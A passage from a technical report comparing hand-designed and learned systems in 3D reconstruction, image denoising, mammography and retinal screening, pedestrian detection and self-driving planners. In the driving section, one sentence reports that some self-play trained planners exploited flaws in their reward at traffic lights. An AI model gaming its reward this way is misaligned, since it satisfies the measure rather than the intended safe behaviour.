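The figure for ORB-SLAM2, the predecessor of ORB-SLAM3, is misleading because Sabour and colleagues deliberately picked views on which it had failed. The "true" camera paths also come from a hand-designed method, which used SIFT and bundle adjustment on the full 360-degree video from which the team cut each clip. This method was accurate to about 7 centimeters on a separate collection with laser measurements. So hand-written geometry could handle many of these places when the camera saw in every direction and something in view was textured and still.

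This test did not include VGGT-Ω, which might have done much better than VGGT-Long. Wang and colleagues report that VGGT-Ω substantially outperforms MegaSaM on moving scenes. On Sintel, a collection of animated film clips, it raised the best score for precise camera estimation from 22.5 to 40.0 out of 100. It also held up better than VGGT when the camera moved far around an object, according to *When Wider Views Fail* (2026).

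Networks and geometry can fail in different ways on the same video. *Why 3D Reconstruction Breaks Down on Under-Ice AUV Video* (2026) describes 62 frames from an underwater robot, of which COLMAP could at first place only two. VGGT produced sensible shapes for all 62, but only in separate pieces. When the researchers tried to join neighboring pieces, the relative scale varied from 0.43 to 1.73 instead of staying close to 1. The robot had moved too little sideways to determine the scale, the same problem as in the one-centimeter example.

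### What the best systems keep

Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys (2026), in *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction*, built GLUEMAP, which combines a neural network with hand-designed geometry. The network reconstructs small groups of overlapping photographs, which helps where surfaces are plain or the overlap is slight. GLUEMAP then moves each point the network tracked to the nearest SIFT keypoint within a pixel, if there is one. Hand-written formulas find the camera rotations and positions that best reconcile all the small reconstructions, and bundle adjustment refines the result. GLUEMAP had the best average rank on all five collections in the team's tests. It can handle tens of thousands of photographs, while networks alone usually run out of memory after several hundred.

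Meza and colleagues measured how much the final step adds. They refined VGGT-Ω's poses by matching SIFT features between nearby photographs and running bundle adjustment. To judge the poses, they built 3D models from them, compared pictures of each model with real photographs, and scored the match in decibels (dB), where an increase of 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error. Over nine scenes, the average was 21.7 dB for VGGT-Ω alone, 27.6 dB for COLMAP and 28.1 dB for VGGT-Ω with refinement. The refined version took less than half as long as COLMAP.

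Hand-designed geometry also helps to train the networks. Wang and colleagues used COLMAP, along with VGGT and learned matchers, to label 0.8 million of the training sequences for VGGT-Ω, which may eventually replace COLMAP.

### Removing noise

In the standard test of image denoising, researchers add random noise of a known strength to a clean photograph, then test how well a program can recover the original. An exact formula describes the noise, but nobody has one for what clean photographs look like.

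BM3D, which Kostadin Dabov and colleagues introduced in 2007, removes noise from photographs by using the similarity between small patches of an image. It stacks patches that look alike and rewrites each stack as a weighted sum of simple wave patterns. The shared structure ends up in a few large weights, while the noise spreads thinly over all the weights. BM3D removes the small weights and converts the rest back into an image.

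On a common set of 68 grayscale photographs with moderate noise, BM3D scores about 28.6 dB. DnCNN, a network that Kai Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, scores 29.2, and the 2022 transformer Restormer scores 29.5. Restormer came fifteen years after BM3D and beats it by slightly under 1 dB, which means that BM3D's squared error is about 1.25 times Restormer's.

Noise from real cameras is less regular than artificial noise. On the Darmstadt collection of real noisy photographs, the hand-written method BM3D scores about 34.5 dB, while a version of the DnCNN network trained on artificial noise scores 32.4. Restormer, a network trained on real noise, reaches 40.0, and BM3D's squared error is about 3.6 times as large. Training on real noise produced a much larger advantage over BM3D than networks had in the artificial test.

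### Does an exact model explain the small gaps?

These results mostly support the idea that hand-designed methods keep up where people can state the problem exactly. Networks did worst when they had to learn geometry that people could already calculate, and bundle adjustment still improves the best networks' results. The denoising gap was small when the noise followed a known formula and large when it didn't.

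But neither SIFT matching nor BM3D's search for similar patches follows from an exact model. SIFT could stay competitive because a later geometric check rejects most of its false matches. An object classifier based on SIFT has no such check, since no formula can show that the label "chair" is inconsistent with the pixels. An exact model also helps only when its assumptions fit the situation. COLMAP's formulas assume a still scene, so they are of little use when a crowd fills the picture.

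For complete hand-designed systems, the advantage looks temporary. Networks already match COLMAP at moderate precision on photographs that favor it, and a combination of learning and geometry beats it on difficult video. Networks are still behind at high precision, but that gap may shrink with more data, as it did between VGGT and VGGT-Ω. Even then, bundle adjustment could remain useful as a final step, because it adds only minutes and removes errors that the networks still make.

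The part of such a system that people can read is unusually useful. They may not know how the network made its first estimate, but they can read the formula that corrects it and see how many pixels separate each predicted point from the observed one. However, this check tests only whether the cameras, points and matches are consistent with one another. If a building has two identical facades, the program may match one to the other and reconstruct both as a single wall, with every observed point still close to its predicted position.

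## How large is the gap in medical screening?

No formula describes what a tumor looks like on an X-ray, so finding tumors is a problem much like finding chairs in photographs, and hand-engineered programs fell behind learned ones in medical screening too. In screening for diabetic eye disease, one hand-engineered program needlessly referred about three times as many people to a specialist as a later version with learned parts, while missing the same amount of disease. Breast screening went through a similar change, but the studies before and after it differ too much to give a single figure for the gap.

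Screening studies report two rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Most people who attend screening don't have the disease, so a few points of specificity affect many more people than a few points of sensitivity. If 5 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity misses one of them and calls back about 100 others for tests they didn't need.

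### Marks on a mammogram

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The program looked for tiny specks of calcium and dense patches, either of which can be a sign of cancer, and marked suspicious ones for a radiologist to check. Programs of that generation typically found candidate spots with hand-written filters, measured features such as size, contrast and shape, and used a small trained classifier to decide which spots to mark.

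Most of the marks that a computer-aided detection program made on mammograms in one test were false alarms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers* describes the test, which covered 120 women. Of these, 31 had interval cancers, which are cancers discovered after a screening that found nothing. The program averaged 2.8 marks per woman. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 women, but it also marked something in 73 of the 89 women without cancer.

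Nineteen radiologists read these mammograms with and without the marks. With the marks, they caught the cancer in 42 percent of readings instead of 32, but they also called women without cancer back for more tests in 24 percent of readings instead of 17. These changes are almost exactly what we would expect if the marks had made the radiologists more willing to call anyone back, without making them better at telling who had cancer.

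CAD spread quickly anyway. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that US radiologists read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 that they read without it. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was 91.6 percent with CAD and 91.4 percent without it. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists using CAD did find slightly more of the very early cancers still confined to the milk ducts, 1.2 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without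 it.

The most optimistic estimate is that CAD increases the number of cancers found by 20 percent. The team also calculated that, at that rate, radiologists would find about one more cancer in every 1,000 women, and would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to benefit from that one correct mark.

CAD may even have done some harm. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without. Earlier research had found that radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the difference in sensitivity because it comes from a subgroup, and clinics may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. Their study measured how much CAD helped radiologists, not how accurate the program was by itself.

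### A randomized trial of learned AI

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 either to this double reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial product based on trained networks. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious spots, as the older CAD had done.

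*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among the 52,872 in the other group. They recalled 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, so the number of needless recalls barely changed. They also did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

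The main question was whether the AI group would have more interval cancers, since many of its mammograms had only one reader. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12 percent fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI could be more than 20 percent higher than without it, and the result ruled that out. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

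The table puts the American and Swedish results on the same scale.

| Per 1,000 screenings | US, no CAD | US, older CAD | Sweden, two readers | Sweden, learned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Recalls | 91 | 87 | 19 | 21 |

The difference between the two countries' results, 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, does not isolate the effect of learning, because the studies differed in other ways. The American study observed ordinary practice, while the Swedish one was an experiment. American radiologists also recalled more than four times as many women, and the researchers there counted interval cancers for at most a year, compared with about two years in Sweden. Transpara also determined how many people read each mammogram, which the older CAD did not do. The closest older arrangement was one radiologist with CAD in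 place of two radiologists. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research on that arrangement in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* and found too little good evidence to say whether it was as good as double reading.

The benefit of the extra cancers found in Sweden is also uncertain. Detections rose by 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers, which cause symptoms before the next screening, fell by only 0.2. Most of the additional cancers were therefore ones that radiologists would have found at a later screening or that might never have caused trouble. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that the benefit is probably real because most of the additional tumors were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But slow-growing tumors that never needed treatment could also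 be small and localized. Later screenings should help settle this. If the AI caught cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer in the AI group.

Learned systems may also be improving more slowly here than they did on ImageNet. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the version of Transpara used in the Swedish trial with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 45.0 percent with the old version and 44.5 percent with the newer one. Several competing systems reach an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 on Norwegian data, which may be close to the most that AI can achieve on its own with these images.

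### Separate detectors for each kind of lesion

Screening for diabetic eye disease gives a much cleaner comparison, because researchers tested a program on the same photographs before and after it gained learned parts. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels in the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors look for lesions in photographs of the retina, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), hemorrhages (spots of blood) and exudates (fatty deposits).

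The Iowa Detection Program, from the University of Iowa, looked for the same lesions. Like other programs of the time, it relied on operations that experts had designed, such as wavelets and procedures that grow or shrink shapes in an image. It combined the lesions it found with a measure of image quality into an index between 0 and 1, then flagged everyone whose index was above a fixed cutoff (Hansen, Abràmoff and colleagues, 2015, *Results of Automated Retinal Image Analysis for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). Lowering the cutoff catches more disease but also flags more people who don't have it.

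*Automated analysis of retinal images for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Folk and colleagues, 2013) tested the program on 874 people with diabetes in France. Three retinal specialists had agreed on which of them needed a referral, and 21.7 percent did. *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues, 2016) tested a version with trained networks on the same photographs, against the same specialists' verdicts. The 2016 paper describes the older program as otherwise essentially identical.

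| | Hand-designed version | Version with networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 59.4% | 87.0% |
| Missed cases per 1,000 | 217 × 0.032 = 7 | 217 × 0.032 = 7 |
| Needless referrals per 1,000 | 783 × 0.406 = 318 | 783 × 0.130 = 102 |

The hand-designed version therefore made about 3.1 times as many needless referrals. The choice of cutoff doesn't explain this, since the AUC, which covers all cutoffs, was 0.937 for the hand-designed version and 0.980 for the new one. If the shortfall from 1 is counted as error, the ratio is again about 3. Several of the researchers worked for IDx, the company behind the new version, but they tested it on a public dataset that they had not used for training.

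Most of the improvement must have come from the higher stages of detection, because the same group had earlier found that learning only the lowest-level wavelets from data improved performance only marginally. Learning the simplest filters had also added little in object recognition.

The old program was still useful. It missed fewer cases than any of the three specialists, whose sensitivities were 71, 80 and 91 percent when they graded the photographs alone. But the most sensitive specialist would have made only about 39 needless referrals per 1,000 people. False alarms are an even bigger problem where the disease is rare. In the Kenyan study, most participants didn't have diabetes, and among those with usable photographs the program flagged 900 people without the disease and 91 with it. Even so, Hansen and colleagues estimated that the program could cut the number of images people had to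 grade by more than 60 percent.

### Readable categories with learned detectors

The newer program kept the old one's overall design. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe separate detectors for microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates, whose outputs go to another trained program that makes the diagnosis. By then the detectors were convolutional networks, except the one for microaneurysms, which still used a bank of features at several scales. People can understand what each detector is supposed to look for, but they can't follow how a network decides that a pale spot is an exudate. (Concept bottlenecks, which make a trained network's decision pass through named concepts, apply the same idea more generally.)

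Because the program detects named lesions, some of its mistakes are easier to explain than those of a network that produces only a diagnosis. For example, it wrongly flagged people under 65 more often than older people. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is because a membrane in younger eyes reflects a lot of light, which the program can mistake for exudates.

These categories may have reduced accuracy somewhat. In late 2016 a network that diagnosed directly from photographs, with no separate lesion detectors, reached 96.1 percent sensitivity and 93.9 percent specificity on the same collection. At those rates it would make 783 × 0.061 = 48 needless referrals per 1,000 people and miss 8 cases. The comparison is rough because different doctors judged who was ill and the training data differed. Taken at face value, it suggests that requiring the program to use lesion categories that doctors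 understand led to about 54 extra needless referrals per 1,000, and that designing the detectors by hand led to another 216, or four-fifths of the difference between the hand-designed program and the direct network.

Results on a public collection are a poor guide to how many cases a program will miss in ordinary use. When staff at ten primary care sites used a nearly identical system on their own patients, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. In that trial, 238 of every 1,000 people needed a referral. The program would miss about 30 of them, compared with 7 at the sensitivity measured on the public collection. Part of the difference arose because the graders in the trial saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program did, which made the test stricter. In 2018 the FDA authorized the system to give results without a doctor checking the images, the first such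 authorization in any field of medicine.

### Comparing the left breast with the right

More recent work on breast cancer risk compares an opaque network with a partly readable version of it. The opaque network, Mirai, was trained on the mammograms of 56,786 patients and estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. A convolutional network extracts features from four images, two of each breast, and a transformer then turns those features into a prediction.

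Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, ran Mirai on collections that contained images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they used a mirror image for the missing one, and it predicted low risk every time. It still predicted low risk when they did the same with patients whose images showed lesions that needed follow-up. Mirai evidently depended on differences between the two breasts.

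The team used this to build AsymMirai, which keeps the convolutional network but replaces the transformer with a procedure that takes a few sentences to describe. The procedure compares the features of the left and right breasts at matching locations and finds the small window where they differ most. It does this for both viewing angles and averages the two results to get the risk score. A doctor can see the chosen windows as red boxes on the mammogram, although the features inside them still come from an opaque network.

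On the same patients, AsymMirai's AUC for cancer within one year was 0.79 and Mirai's was 0.84. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. The error ratios are about 1.3 and 1.2, much lower than the ratio of about 3 for the hand-designed retinal program.

Turning these scores into numbers of patients requires some assumptions. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 will have cancer within a year, that a clinic sets the cutoff so that 10 percent of the others get extra tests, and that the risk scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. An AUC of 0.84 then means that the clinic flags 55 percent of the women with cancer, and an AUC of 0.79 means that it flags 44 percent:

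- Mirai: 5 × 0.55 = 2.75 women;
- AsymMirai: 5 × 0.44 = 2.2 women.

The readable version would fail to flag about one more woman with cancer in every 2,000. The real loss could be larger, because Donnelly and colleagues trained AsymMirai on other patients from the test database, while Mirai's training patients came from elsewhere. That probably gave AsymMirai an advantage, since Mirai's accuracy varies between populations.

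Doctors also have readable risk formulas that don't use networks, such as the Tyrer-Cuzick model, which estimates risk from a questionnaire on family history and other factors. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison in which the Tyrer-Cuzick model had a five-year AUC of 0.61 and Mirai had 0.67. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports a much larger gap. The Tyrer-Cuzick model scored 0.57, while a new network scored between 0.78 and 0.90, depending on how many years ahead it predicted, and Mirai did about as well as the new network. Legibility doesn't explain all of these gaps, because the questionnaire contains no information from the mammogram and a network may be detecting a tumor that is already there.

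AsymMirai's red boxes can help doctors decide when to distrust its scores. One woman without cancer got a moderate risk score because her implant was visible in one image but not in the matching one. Another got a high score partly because of poor positioning during the X-ray. A doctor could spot either problem by looking at the box. Mirai rated the first woman's risk as low but made the same mistake as AsymMirai about the second, and didn't show why.

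The boxes may also show when to trust the score. When AsymMirai selected nearly the same place in successive screenings, its AUC for cancer within three years was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for all patients. This result covers only 183 of the 8,408 women with enough follow-up. It needs confirmation on new patients because the group is small and the team chose its definition of "nearly the same place" after comparing several on the same patients.

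## How large is the gap in driving?

A self-driving car has to work out what is around it (perception) and then decide how to move (planning). In perception, the gap resembles the one in medical screening. The best hand-engineered pedestrian detectors missed more than three times as many people as a later neural network. In planning, a rule-based program beat the learned planners of 2023 by about 20 points out of 100, and rule-based planners still led on some tests in 2026.

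### Finding pedestrians

The Caltech benchmark is two and a half hours of video from a car driving through Los Angeles, with hand-drawn boxes around about 2,300 pedestrians. The usual score is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.

*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) compared more than forty detectors on this test. The oldest, from 2003, missed 95 percent of pedestrians. A later design that used color and HOG-like gradients missed 56 percent, and an exhaustive search for the best regions to pool over lowered that to 50 percent. Training on Caltech's own video instead of an older collection of photographs lowered it to 35 percent. The team then added more filters, motion between frames and a detector for pairs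 of people, and reached 22.5 percent, the best result at the time.

Networks had no advantage in 2014, two years after AlexNet. The leading networks, part models and decision forests (which add up the votes of many small decision trees) all missed about 37 percent. Most of the successful networks started from hand-designed edge and color features, and nobody had yet reported results from one pretrained on ImageNet. That probably mattered, because the standard Caltech training set has only about 1,600 pictures of pedestrians, according to Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*

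The best hand-engineered detector of 2015, Checkerboards, missed 18.5 percent. It computes ten maps of an image's gradients and colors, runs 61 small filters over each map and passes the results to a decision forest. To save time, Zhang and colleagues replaced the 61 filters with nine, whose purposes are also easier to see. Their version ran six times as fast and missed 19.2 percent, so the clearer filters raised the miss rate by less than one point. People still couldn't have followed its decisions. An earlier forest of the same type had 2,048 trees with three comparisons each, or 6,144 comparisons for every window.

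The team also corrected Caltech's labels and used networks to rescore the windows their detector picked out. The table gives miss rates on the corrected labels.

| Detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Checkerboards | 15.8% |
| Nine filters | 17.2% |
| Nine filters, trained on better labels | 13.0% |
| The same, rescored by AlexNet | 17.2% |
| The same, rescored by VGG, a larger network | 11.7% |
| The same, with VGG and adjusted boxes | 10.0% |
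| SADet, a network from 2020 | 3.8% |

AlexNet made the results worse, and better labels helped more than VGG did. Both networks were good at rejecting trees and traffic lights but gave high scores to windows that were slightly off the person. Human experts looking at the same single frames outperformed every detector. When set to find about 95 percent of pedestrians, the best detectors of 2015 made ten times as many errors as the experts.

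The network described in *SADet* (2020) was close to the best of its time. The best purely hand-engineered detector in the table missed 3.4 times as many pedestrians (13.0 / 3.8). Some of this difference comes from data, since SADet was first trained on a second collection of street scenes. Hand-engineered detectors also received little attention after 2016.

A low miss rate on Caltech doesn't guarantee a low one on other datasets. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) reports that specialized pedestrian networks did poorly on datasets they had not trained on, while an unadapted general object detector did much better. The likely reason is that researchers had tuned the specialized designs to the popular tests. In one comparison in *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), the general detector made nearly twice as many errors as a specialized one on familiar data but fewer on unfamiliar data.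 Hand-engineered detectors had the same weakness, as the difference between 35 and 50 percent for one design shows.

### A planner made of rules

People can write down much of what good driving involves, such as staying on the road, not hitting anything, moving forward and braking gently. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents PDM-Closed, a planner that turns these aims into a calculation. It runs in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The simulator gives the planner a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything nearby, so the test doesn't involve perception.

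PDM-Closed builds on a formula from 2000 for following the car in front:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the distance to the car in front and s* is a safety margin. The designers choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ, which controls how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, the target speed is 15 m/s and the safety margin is 10 meters. At 7.5 m/s, with another car 20 meters ahead, the acceleration is 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 m/s², so the car speeds up. If the distance shrinks to 8 meters, the acceleration is 1 − 0.06 − 1.56 = −0.62 m/s², so the car slows down.

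Before setting off, the program searches the map for the lanes along its route and finds their center line. It then repeats these steps as it drives:

1. Forecast where other road users will be, assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction.
2. Create 15 candidate paths by applying the formula with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, along the center line and one meter to either side of it.
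3. Simulate how the car would move over the next four seconds if it tried to follow each candidate.
4. Score each simulated path for obeying traffic rules, making progress and being comfortable.
5. Choose the path with the highest score, or brake hard if even that path leads to a collision within two seconds.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios lasting 15 seconds each, PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to it. The best learned planner scored 73 and 72 in the same two tests. Even the car-following formula alone scored 76 and 77. The learned planners had trained to predict where a human driver would go and did this well, but when they controlled the car, small errors added up until the car was somewhere the human driver had never been.

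The test suited PDM-Closed in several ways. The planner's scoring formula closely resembles nuPlan's, and the simulated traffic used the same car-following formula as the planner. Few ordinary scenarios require lane changes, which it couldn't make. Its forecasts were crude, but in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), giving it perfect forecasts of other cars' movements raised its score only from 92.8 to 93.8.

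A version with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, but that component changed only the part of the plan beyond the first two seconds, which the car's controller didn't use. The challenge also rewarded predicting the human driver's path, so the win doesn't show that learning improved the driving.

### Have learned planners caught up?

On ordinary scenarios, learned planners have barely caught up with the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW, a planner from 2025, learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists its Val14 score with reactive traffic as 93.8, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. With replayed traffic, the best learned planner in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) scored 92.7, a tenth of a point below PDM-Closed.

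Much of PDM-Closed's trouble on harder scenarios came from a few missing abilities. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) built an improved version, RAD, which can change lanes, search for a new route at every step and relax some traffic rules when something blocks the road. The table combines results from *RAD-LAD*, Le Large and colleagues, and *Learning from Mistakes*, all with reactive traffic.

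| Test | PDM-Closed | RAD | Best purely learned | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, ordinary driving | 92.1 | above 92.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Test14-hard, cases difficult for PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| interPlan, rare situations | 42 | 72 | 40 | 74 |

The table leaves out a learned planner that scored 78.4 on Test14-hard after training on the test's own scenarios. RAD isn't entirely hand-designed, because some of its candidate paths come from grouping recorded human drives. But a person can inspect each of those paths and see why RAD gave it the score it did.

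The interPlan test adds hazards such as crashed cars, jaywalkers and construction zones to nuPlan scenarios. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced the test and reported that PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. The drop looked like the brittleness people expect from rules, although PDM-Closed still scored higher than any other planner there. RAD's score of 72 suggests that many of these situations mostly required the ability to drive around obstacles, rather than learning or subtle judgment.

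Learned planners look better on Test14-hard when the other cars replay their recorded movements. The best learned planner scored 79.4, compared with 75.3 for a rule-based planner in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) and 65.1 for PDM-Closed. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that more realistic traffic also changes the planners' ranking, so a lead of two or three points in the table means little.

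PDM-Closed's lead of 20 to 35 points over the purely learned planners in *Dash2Sim* (2026) is harder to dismiss. The study tested planners in simulated road work zones with replayed traffic. The learned planners had trained on a million nuPlan scenarios, but not on these work zones. PDM-Closed scored only 53, and a planner that combined learning with rules did slightly better.

GIGAFLOW's success may also be hard to repeat. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners in a similar way and fell short of its results. Some of their planners exploited flaws in the reward for behavior at traffic lights, and the training gave them no reason to stop at stop signs. In a hand-written planner, a programmer would also have to add the rule about stop signs, but a reviewer could notice that it was missing before the car drove.

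### Readable planning with learned perception

In nuPlan, rule-based planners have perfect information. Look tested whether they still work when their information about the road comes from a network. UniAD, a network from 2023, turns camera images into a planned path and produces intermediate outputs that people can read, such as detected objects, forecasts of their movement and a map of where the car can drive. Look replaced only UniAD's final planner, testing each of sixteen textbook methods in its place.

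The test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100, and nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher. The best one, which scored 41.8, searches for a path that the car can steer around stationary obstacles, then adjusts the steering and speed to avoid the forecast positions of moving cars. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, this planner hit the stationary car 13 times and UniAD's planner hit it 31 times.

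The textbook planner started more slowly than UniAD's, but its lead was largest where the two drove at similar speeds, so caution doesn't explain it. It had no advantage against cars that swerved toward it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't include the swerve. A readable planner can't make up for such errors in the network that supplies its information. Of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner also hit a car in 131 and completed the route in 31.

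A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. It uses its own perception, so we can't tell whether it plans better than the textbook planner. UniAD is also only one network, and its planner may be weaker than newer ones.

Another way to combine the two is to have a network propose a path and readable code check it. Le Large and colleagues' system, Mosaic, takes one path from PDM-Closed and one from a largely learned planner. A short program rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision, scores what remains and chooses the better one. If it rejects both, the car brakes hard.

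This combination caused 40 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios of Val14 without the check and 16 with it. Ten of those 16 came from faults in the benchmark that no planner could have avoided. With the check, it scored 94.2, slightly higher than GIGAFLOW. In this case, adding a readable part made the system both safer and more capable. Developers can look up which planner proposed a rejected path and why the program rejected it, though they still can't see why the network proposed it.

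### Crash records

Companies have kept different amounts of readable code. In early 2024, according to its release notes, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ for city driving with a single network trained on video. Waymo has described a more modular system, in which networks pass on explicit lists of objects and road features and a separate layer checks planned paths. But Waymo's cars still rely on networks for most of their perception and planning, so even perfect crash data would only let us compare two mostly learned systems, one of which keeps more structure that people can inspect.

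The most useful figures for Waymo come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's own figure, which is a larger reduction because it covers only serious crashes.

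These averages combine cities with different results. Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026) reports that the advantage over human drivers is widest in Phoenix, while Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports Austin as an exception to the good overall result.

Tesla says that its Full Self-Driving software has one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 414 city crashes and 536 highway crashes with airbags deployed from January to September 2026, up 186 and 160 percent from a year earlier. Much of this increase must come from people driving more miles with the software, though the newsletter argues that crashes grew faster than miles. The share of those miles driven in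 cities also rose from 36 to 42 percent, which would probably raise the crash rate even if the software had not changed. Tesla's driverless Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but we can't calculate their crash rate without knowing how many miles they drove.

We can't use these records to decide whether Waymo's structure makes it safer than Tesla. Most Teslas that use the software have a person behind the wheel who can take over, so their record reflects the software and the driver together. Waymo's cars have no driver, but they operate only in areas the company has chosen, and they use lidar and radar as well as cameras. US regulators also require operators of driverless cars to report even fairly minor crashes, but require makers of driver-assistance systems to report only the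 more serious ones. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes.

Insurers also want more data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they price automated miles differently from human ones, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. To measure how much capability readable planning loses, someone would have to run different planners in the same cars on the same roads, as Look did in simulation.

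### What vehicle safety rules require

Safety standards treat written code and trained networks differently. For ordinary vehicle software, the international standard ISO 26262 recommends simple components, strict coding rules and inspection, which tend to make code legible. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in vehicles, developers should set safety requirements for the learned part, show that their data cover the conditions it will meet, analyze how it could fail, test it and monitor it in use. They then have to use this evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

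Explaining how a network works can support that argument, but ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't require the network to be readable by people. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles don't require it either. Under those rules, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety processes and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer must report safety problems after the vehicle goes into service.

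A company can therefore use an opaque network if it has enough evidence about how the car behaves. Readable checks could still make approval easier because reviewers can inspect a program like Mosaic's collision check as ordinary code. The company then needs less evidence about the network for any failure the check reliably catches.

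## Does the gap shrink when robustness and guarantees are what count?

Most of the scores so far measure average accuracy on images much like the ones used to build the systems. Someone who has to show that a system is safe may care more about unfamiliar images, deliberate attacks, the privacy of people in the training data, or proof that a certain failure won't happen. Hand-designed features haven't held up better against attack than networks in the little research that compares the two. They did beat learned features for a few years when training had to protect privacy. Readable code has its clearest advantage when a property has to be proved, but only if someone can write that property down.

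### New photographs

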